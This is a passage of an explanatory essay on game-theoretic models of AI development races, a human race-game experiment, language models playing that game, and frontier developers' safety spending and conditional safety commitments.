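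This gives some support to people who want a wide American lead, but it equally supports making defeat less frightening. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. The belief that the winner will dominate everyone else has the opposite effect, because it raises enmity.

The percentages shouldn't be taken literally, because the model assumes that half the safety work removes half the risk and that all of it removes the risk completely. If the last month of work matters most, a short lead is worse than the table shows. If the best available precautions still leave a large risk, even a long lead won't make the winner safe.

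### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

The two teams above each know their own capability and the other's. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know neither.

In the last case, every team chooses the same safety level, *s*. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to another team, so it gains ε*se*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the team takes complete precautions.

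A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. Strong teams are more careful because they are probably ahead. The table gives the overall chance of disaster for several cases, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
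| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Once teams know their own capability, also learning their rivals' helps in some cases but not in others.

In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, a *μ* of 2, and capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own capability, each assumes it is probably ahead. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.95 and wins with a 5% chance of disaster. If they learn how close they are, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.1 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

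Knowledge has the opposite effect when the teams' capabilities are far apart. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.2, the stronger team takes a 40% risk if it doesn't know its rival is weak, and no risk if it does.

The first effect becomes more important as *μ* grows. When capabilities are private, only a weak team can be a dangerous winner. With two teams, the winner is weak only if both are, and the chance of that falls as 1/*μ*². When capabilities are public, the race is dangerous whenever the two teams are close, and the chance of that falls more slowly, as 1/*μ*.

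Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real AI developers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. This no longer describes the leading companies well, because public rankings show roughly where their released models stand, though each company can still keep its best unreleased model secret.

### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

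The 2013 model assumes that the highest score wins for certain, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a probability. If the two states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 99% if it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into the 2013 one.

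More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate, with an enmity of 0.9 and a *μ* of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6, and safer when it is lower.

This happens because luck has different effects when states know each other's capabilities and when capabilities are private. Two evenly matched states that know each other's strength cut corners because a tiny advantage would settle the race. When luck also affects who wins, a tiny advantage is worth much less, so both quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, the states that take risks are mostly the weaker ones, and luck gives them a better chance of winning with an unsafe system.

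The claim that information makes races more dangerous holds only under certain conditions, and it is hard to say whether AI development meets them. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the technology improves on an existing one and developers know what extra effort will achieve. Frontier AI seems to fit that description. But Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with a fraction of the compute, which suggests that a large advantage in resources is less decisive than one might expect.

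Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the atomic bomb race became more decisive over time. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily to build a bomb quickly. They also describe South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons from 1979 without setting off a race. These cases show how the model might work, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

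Two extensions of the model make states less careful. If the loser's system can also cause a disaster, each state benefits less from its own care, so it takes fewer precautions. This is realistic for AI, since a developer in second place still trains and runs dangerous models. Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume, but do not show, that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do. If so, a democracy will be less careful when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

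A long lead may also be less reassuring than the 2013 model implies. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that is behind can deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the trailing state holds off unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of this work found that a larger gap makes the race riskier when the rivals are very hostile.

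### Whether more developers make a race more dangerous

In the 2013 model, adding teams always raises the risk when capabilities are public or completely unknown, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 8, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 1.2% to 0.1%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

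In that model, each new team brings its own capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead split a fixed pool of resources among the firms, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. With more firms, the industry puts more into speed in total, and a disaster is more likely if someone reaches AGI.

They also find that above a critical number of firms, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A company that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well race for a chance of winning.

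To see how this can happen, suppose nine companies are racing, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which everyone loses 100 points, and the winner gets 100 points if there is no catastrophe. A tenth company that stays out expects to lose 50 points. If it joins with a one-in-ten chance of being first, and the chance of catastrophe stays the same, it expects to lose 45. Joining is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than about 4.5 percentage points, even though the company would be better off if nobody raced.

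This could explain why some AI executives warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation but keep building AI. It doesn't show that they are sincere, because a company might also support rules that hurt its competitors more than itself.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are more firms than the critical number, it also makes a disaster more likely once AGI arrives, but when there are fewer, it makes a disaster less likely, because firms use some of the extra resources for safety. Restrictions on compute could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few developers, at least if delay has no value of its own, which people who want more time for safety research would dispute.

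Other models differ on how the number of competitors affects racing. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players risk a shared catastrophe if they go beyond an unknown threshold, and adding players makes them less reckless. Going from one competitor to two matters most. Polborn later co-wrote the model with the opposite result, so the difference comes from the assumptions, not from rival schools of thought. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that adding labs makes each one race harder if, for a given research effort, the danger from the whole industry doesn't depend on the number of labs.

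In a contest between states, enmity could matter as much as the number of teams. In the 2013 model with public capabilities and a *μ* of 2, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 45% chance of disaster, compared with 42% for two teams with an enmity of 1. Merging the companies in each country might therefore barely reduce the risk if it replaced five commercial rivals with two hostile governments. If enmity stayed at 0.5, merging them would cut the risk to 23%.

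### A race game with human players

These models calculate what rational players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied what people actually do by pairing participants online and asking them to act as rival technology companies.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Two players who chose Safe earned 1 point each, and two who chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

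The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if the winner had chosen it in every round. Losers did not face this risk. The table shows a player's average earnings if both players always make the same choice.

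| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 60%, both players do best if both are always Safe, but a player who expects the other to be Unsafe should be Unsafe too. This resembles the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see in a race to superintelligence. However, a player can gain a lot by cheating only a little. Against someone who is always Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the race by half a step. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, the cheater has only a 10% chance of losing everything and earns about 99 points on average.

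Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Their average age was 28.5, and 44% were South African. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. The 10% group, added later, took modestly more risks than the others (about a third of a standard deviation). The experimenters had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured by their choice of gamble in a separate task, would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but the data didn't show this either.

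The clearest other pattern they found was that people responded to their opponents. When a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. But a different analysis, which allows for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout, puts the figure at about 1.3 times, and that result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

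The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, for example from a 50% chance to 57%. This effect was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice in the game. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates are reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han label these analyses as exploratory, and someone would need to repeat the experiment with this prediction made in advance before giving the finding much weight.

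### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game and compared them with the human players. The share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds varied greatly.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
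| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but its choices depend much less on what its opponent does. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a human's next choice, with 48% of the predictive weight in a statistical model, compared with only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to humans on this measure, at 51%, although it chose Unsafe far less often. Humans also played in more varied ways than any single model. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns, people showed all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

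Being behind had no consistent effect. In games with three to five players and no special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. When the instructions described a company executive who liked risk, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 50% when last. This may be partly because Unsafe choices put a player in the lead, so the leaders include the players already most inclined to take risks. Adding players had no consistent effect either, and it also changed the payoffs and the instructions, so these games can't show whether having more developers is more dangerous.

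Instructions that described the executive as most risk-loving, rather than most cautious, raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5, the level of risk in the game mattered even more. Without instructions about attitudes to risk, it almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when the maximum was 90%. If governments ever let AI systems advise on a race, the wording of an official's request might still change the advice a great deal, even when the strategic situation is the same.

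It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race. In a separate test that replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the results depended on which letter stood for which choice. That test doesn't show that the newer models were confused, but it is a good reason not to treat a plausible series of moves as evidence of a strategy.

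### How far such games can stand in for governments

The human experiment can't show that racing makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. The experimenters varied the risk and kept the competition the same. To measure the effect of competition, they would need another group who developed the technology alone, or whose pay didn't depend on finishing first.

In the game, only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player could avoid the risk entirely by losing. In the 2013 model, a disaster hurts everyone, so a government can't protect itself from a rival's dangerous AI by falling behind. Real governments might therefore be more careful than the players, since they have more to lose from a disaster, or less careful, since giving up the race wouldn't make them safe.

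Governments also differ from the players, who each decided alone, within two minutes, for a £2 prize. A government has advisers, spies and opponents at home, and it can talk to its rival, which the players couldn't do. The players always knew the score and whether the other had just chosen Safe or Unsafe, but a government rarely sees its rival's choices clearly. In the late 1950s, the United States built missiles in response to a Soviet lead that didn't exist. AI companies make many of the relevant decisions, and their conduct is better evidence about them than any game.

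The tendency to copy a rival's risky behaviour seems the experimental finding most likely to carry over to governments. It agrees with many earlier experiments on repeated games, and even a government that dislikes risk could conclude that being the only careful one is too dangerous. The size of the effect probably won't carry over. These models also leave out agreements in which each side is careful only as long as inspectors confirm that the other is. Under such agreements, knowing more about a rival could make both sides safer even if the race is highly decisive. Some newer models let rivals change speed as the danger grows, instead of choosing a level of safety once.

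War games, such as the one Katzke and Futerman cite, give players more of the choices that governments have, including military conflict. The online players couldn't choose conflict, so a player who was losing could catch up only by choosing Unsafe. How people respond to falling behind may depend largely on what other options they have in the game.

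## Recent models of when rivals race and when they hold back

In several recent race models, rivals can watch each other and change speed during the race, so one can hold back on condition that the other does too. Holding back can then be in both rivals' interest without anyone forcing them, but only if the danger is large enough and each can see what the other is doing.

### Two rivals and the speed of safety research

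*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, a fraction of that maximum. There is no danger while the more capable company's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

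A company's profit grows at a rate α when its own AI advances at full speed, and shrinks at a rate β when its rival's AI does. If both race, each company's profit grows at α − β. If both "pace", meaning they keep their AI exactly level with safety research, each company's profit grows at only *g*(α − β), but without any risk.

Suppose the companies discount future profits at 5% a year (*r*), α − β is 4%, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed. Pacing makes profits grow by 2% a year, so it is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.02), or 33.3 times current annual profit. Racing makes them grow by 4%, but the yearly risk of disaster acts like extra discounting. At a constant risk of 1%, racing is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.04 + 0.01), or 50 times current annual profit, so both companies prefer it. At 3% it is worth only 25 times, so both prefer to pace. Their preference switches at a risk of 2%, which is (1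 − *g*)(α − β), the growth that each company gives up when both slow down.

When the yearly risk is above 2%, the companies would both be better off slowing down, yet they may still race. A company that slows down loses (1 − *g*)α of growth from its own AI. It gets (1 − *g*)β back only if its rival slows down too, because the rival's progress then hurts it less. When the companies are level, slowing down alone doesn't reduce the danger, since the rival's AI still advances faster than safety research. If one company is ahead, slowing down can give it a short safe period that lasts until the rival catches up. Against a rival that always races, slowing down is worthwhile for the leader only if the yearly risk is above (1 − *g*)α.

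This upper cutoff depends on α itself, not just on α − β. If α is 10% and β is 6%, it is 5%.

| Yearly risk | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.3 | 50 | Racing only |
| 3% | 33.3 | 25 | Racing or pacing |
| 6% | 33.3 | 14.3 | Pacing only |

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. A much simpler game has the same three regions. If the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had to play either always Safe or always Unsafe, both playing Unsafe would be the only equilibrium when the maximum risk was below about 52%, and both playing Safe would be the only equilibrium when it was above 92%.

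Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the companies give up less growth. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 1% and 2.5%, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a 3% risk.

The companies' choice also depends on how far AI is already ahead of safety research. To let safety research catch up, both would have to pause, earning flat profits while the risk continued. At a 3% risk, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that they would wait up to about 6.4 years. If safety research needed longer than that, both would rather keep racing and accept the danger. If the model is roughly right, this is a good argument for slowing down early.

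In the model, safety research advances at the same speed whatever the companies do, so the model can't show whether competition reduces safety budgets. The companies also consider only their own lost profits when they weigh the risk of a disaster. If they cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### Hidden progress and slow monitoring

Pacing works only if each company soon finds out when the other speeds up. AI developers use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model and deploying it. During the lag, a cheating company can build a lead that it keeps even if its rival starts racing once it finds out.

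The companies can't sustain pacing at any lag if the risk is below the lower cutoff, but they can sustain it at every lag if the risk is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, pacing works only up to a maximum lag. At a 3% risk, with α at 10% and β at 6%, that maximum is nearly 12 years, so a delay of a few months would hardly matter. But if profits depended far more on being ahead, with α at 100% and β at 96%, the maximum would be about seven months. Outside evaluators who track unreleased models could shorten the lag, and companies might benefit from letting them in.

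More information can make a race more dangerous in the 2013 model, but in this one it reduces the danger, because rivals can respond to what they learn by slowing down together.

An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a company that stops can never restart, and that its rival hears about the stop only after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which both companies race until disaster, because a company that stopped would fall behind and face the danger from its rival's work long before the rival followed. If news travels fast enough, both companies eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would prefer to stop second, so development can go further than it would if they saw each other's decisions immediately.

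Trust has a similar effect. Suppose both companies would be better off stopping immediately, but each suspects that the other will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, and if it is weak, two rational companies are very likely to stop. Faster monitoring can do harm when suspicion is moderate. A company that expects to hear quickly about its rival's stop loses little by waiting, so it may refuse to stop first.

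### The contest for a prize and neglect of harm to others

Companies might race because each wants to beat the others, or because much of the harm they risk falls on others. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates these causes in a model of three AI developers. The model covers a takeoff from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that is better than human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much compute to use to make its AI more capable. Using more brings its profits sooner and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. A catastrophe caused by any one developer destroys the value of all three.

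The central quantity in Gan's model is the cut in risk a developer would require to accept a month's delay. Gan measures it in cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profits, the developers would accept the delay if it cut cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for getting their profits later. A developer deciding alone would require a cut of 0.75 points, because it counts only a third of the hazard from its own speed. The delay would also reduce its chance of winning the prize, which raises the required cut to 8.25 points.

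| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the harm from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

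(The 37 months is calculated from Gan's formula.)

The two causes reinforce each other, so their relative importance depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after developers already count all the harm from their own research closes only 39% of the gap. The prize's average share is 65%.

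One developer's restraint achieves fairly little. If one developer cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it applied to everyone.

Requiring more safety work helps, but much less than limiting speed. If every developer had to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, the risk from racing would fall to 53.6%. With the same safety share, a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%. Racing developers would offset part of the benefit of more safety work by putting all their remaining compute into capability research. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that sets no speed limit.

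This probably exaggerates how far real companies would go. If developers used 25% of their compute for safety and 75% for capability research, they would have none left for customers. This can happen in the model because developers earn no income from customers during the takeoff.

### Which of Gan's results depend on the inputs

The 18 months and 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and makes the prize important enough to produce that behaviour. Gan's contribution is to work out what would change under other rules.

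| Changed assumption | Catastrophe risk when racing | Under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 6% |
| Full-speed risk is 25% | 25% | 4% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 75% | 4% |
| Two developers instead of three | 53% | 6% |
| Four or five developers | 81% | 6% |
| Safety research is 25% less productive | 89% | 7% |
| Safety research is 25% more productive | 66% | 5% |

The common rule is much safer in every row, so that result doesn't depend on one particular number, but it does require that delay make AI safer. If the extra time produced no safety knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even developers under a common rule would go as fast as they could.

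The explanation for racing is more sensitive to the assumed risk. At a full-speed risk of 25%, the prize accounts for an average of 44% of the gap, so neglect of harm to others becomes the larger cause. Below a risk of about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because developers would go faster than that even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers have found median risk estimates of 5–10%, although those don't refer specifically to a full-speed takeoff.

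Gan also finds that if every developer published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would speed up everyone's AI, so each would take account of the whole danger. But the model leaves out foreign competitors, who could read the discoveries too.

### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about states. In this model, which first appeared in December 2025, two states decide when to deploy AGI. It works safely with probability π and is then worth *V*, of which the loser gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each state *D*. The first state to deploy also pays a cost, *I*. The expected payoffs are

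leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The disaster would harm both states equally, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). But deploying has a positive expected value only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where each state deploys even though it expects a net loss.

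Suppose the winner takes everything, the chance of safety is 50%, *V* is 50, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. Deploying first is worth 25 − 50 − 1, or −26, while following is worth −50, so leading is better even though both are bad.

This comparison assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy. If both waited, each would get 0, which is better than the −26 from deploying. A state should therefore wait if it thinks its rival is more than 48% likely to wait too. If the disaster were ten times worse, deploying would be worth −476 and following −500, and a 5% chance would be enough. Only a state that is certain its rival will deploy can ignore the size of the disaster.

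Tan defends the assumption that the rival will accelerate by default, arguing that the race has already begun. This may describe how some governments think, but it excludes the conditional restraint that Fudenberg and Koh study. The two models therefore differ on the effect of warning shots, which are accidents that reveal the danger without destroying everyone. Tan expects an accident to change little unless governments respond by changing the rewards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, learning that the risk is higher can make pacing possible.

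Fear of the disaster can even speed up the race if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. In the example, suppose a state thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's AI has a 40% chance. Leading would then reduce its expected loss from disaster by 10, so it would want to deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. The argument that the United States should lead because China would be more reckless has this structure, and Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States.

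Tan proposes making whoever deploys unsafe AI pay for it, or guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits. To remove the suicide region, the payment would have to be twice one state's loss from the disaster, which nobody could afford if the disaster were global. The guaranteed share would have to be almost half in the example above. Smaller payments or shares would still help, but states would need to believe that a winner with overwhelming power would keep its promise.

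Tan is also cautious about inspections. Inspections reassure a state while its rival is clearly far from AGI. Near the end of the race, however, a trailing state might learn from them that it is about to lose and respond by deploying an unsafe system first.

### What changes when the players are states

Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government that cares about its citizens' lives has far more to lose in a disaster than a company concerned with profits, which makes restraint easier. But no authority can impose a common rule on two great powers, and a military project might never have a public release that reveals its progress.

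States may also care more about their relative position. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. It concludes that both sides will cut safety work to the minimum, because any state that pauses alone becomes less secure.

The effect is more mixed if states can respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, if β rises from 6% to 9%, a rival's progress almost cancels out a state's own. The lower cutoff then falls from 2% to 0.5%, because the two sides gain very little by racing together, while the upper cutoff stays at 5%. Strong rivalry therefore makes pacing possible at much lower risk, but a race can still happen. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two states that can race or pause, and argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in their own interest if racing is harmful enough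 to them.

### How long two countries could keep a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the takeoff model to two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. It has less left to learn as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | If the danger continues until both finish |
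|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The leader's pause helps much more than one developer's restraint did, because the leader's AI causes 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk in a race. In the first column, the leader's pause does almost as well as a joint pause of the same length, which leaves a 27% risk. But it uses up the whole lead, and the model assumes the follower doesn't change its plans in response.

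The second column is far worse because the follower's AI remains dangerous after the leader has finished. To get the first column's results, the winner must end the danger from the other country, perhaps by using its AI defensively. Most of the benefit from a pause therefore depends on what happens after somebody wins, which the model doesn't cover.

Some domestic safety rules could backfire if the other country kept racing. If the leader had no rival, a monthly limit on risk would lower the risk from its own AI from 75% to 65%. With a rival, the same limit would raise the total risk from 80% to 97%, under the first column's assumption. The limit slows the leader mostly near the end of the race, so the follower can catch up when both countries' systems are most dangerous.

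A joint pause can last longer than a pause by the leader alone, but each country has to be able to catch the other cheating in time to respond. This gets harder as the pause goes on, because compute keeps growing and a secret Chinese or American project that started later would have more chips and progress faster. In Gan's example, a secret project by the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year later, and 5.7 months if it began two years later.

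The less time the countries have to respond, the more monitoring they need, and neither will pay more for it than the agreement is worth. With Gan's made-up values, they can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to at least 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries also agreed to do equal safety research and could verify it, they could sustain the agreement for 25.5 months.

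An agreement between more equal countries is harder to keep. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement to hold at the original monitoring cost. China's smaller share of compute makes an agreement easier in this respect, but its best models may be less than six months behind.

The monitoring in the main example also has only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a secret project would still succeed about two times out of three. A government worried about its survival would probably demand better monitoring, and might then find the agreement too expensive.

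Deterrence also requires each country to believe that if it cheated and was caught, the other would restart its own programme. Gan's main example assumes a lower risk from racing than the takeoff model's 80%. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so the threat to restart isn't believable. It becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the threat is believable immediately, but avoiding a race is worth less, so the countries would stop paying for monitoring within days.

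## What AI developers spend on safety under competition

Theory and experiments suggest that developers take less care when a rival is close. Testing this against real conduct would ideally involve comparing each company's safety budget over several years, before and after its competitors caught up. The public evidence is far more limited, though 2026 provided some useful figures and several examples of developers showing restraint to their own disadvantage.

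### How much compute goes to safety

Anthropic measured how it used its compute from July 13 to 20, 2026. Safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, used twice as much as safety work.

Anthropic pointed out that the share of compute it spends on safety doesn't represent its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Someone who spends a month reading a model's answers for signs of deception may use very few chips. Anthropic also decided for itself what counted as safety work, and data from a single week can't show whether the share is rising or falling.

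In dollars, 6% of research compute is still a lot. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If research took 40–60% of that (it took about 60% in 2025), the compute for safety was worth $240–360 million, or 2–4% of all compute and infrastructure spending. At that rate, it would come to about $1–1.4 billion a year, more than twice the $433 million Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023.

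Competition may have increased Anthropic's safety spending in absolute terms by making the company grow quickly. Whether the increase is enough depends on how much more there is to check. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research work in February 2026 and about 26% in August. That month, one automated system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions by AI agents. According to IT之家, another flags about 100,000 conversations a week for closer inspection, and roughly 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

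In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate to slow development, which hints that competition matters. The safety share would plausibly rise, but Anthropic was referring to all its measurements and didn't say whether they would go up or down.

### Money from governments and donors

Governments spend very little on AI safety by comparison. Britain gave its AI safety body an initial £100 million in 2023. In 2024, Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $10 million about every six minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Open Philanthropy, a large private American funder, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025.

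These are start-up budgets and a single round of grants, all more than a year old, so they don't add up to a world total. But they suggest that the companies selling frontier models control much of the money for studying whether those models are safe.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous AI capabilities. Under the revision, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to avoid meaningfully increasing the overall danger.

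In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards, whatever anyone else did. It dropped that promise from its policy in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This reasoning makes some sense, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a company that holds back makes the world only slightly safer. Conditional promises are also how restraint survives in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But OpenAI's clause lets it lower its standards when a competitor is careless, without requiring it to raise them when a competitor is careful. Neither company limited its reasoning to foreign rivals, so an American competitor could have the same effect as a Chinese one.

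Testing periods have shortened too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, when it had previously given them several months. People close to the company blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both explanations could be true, since a test can be improved and shortened at the same time. But some problems take time to appear, and one person who had tested GPT-4 said certain dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months of testing.

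Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report some weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. Customers were using the model before outsiders could read the test results, though the delay doesn't mean that Google skipped the tests.

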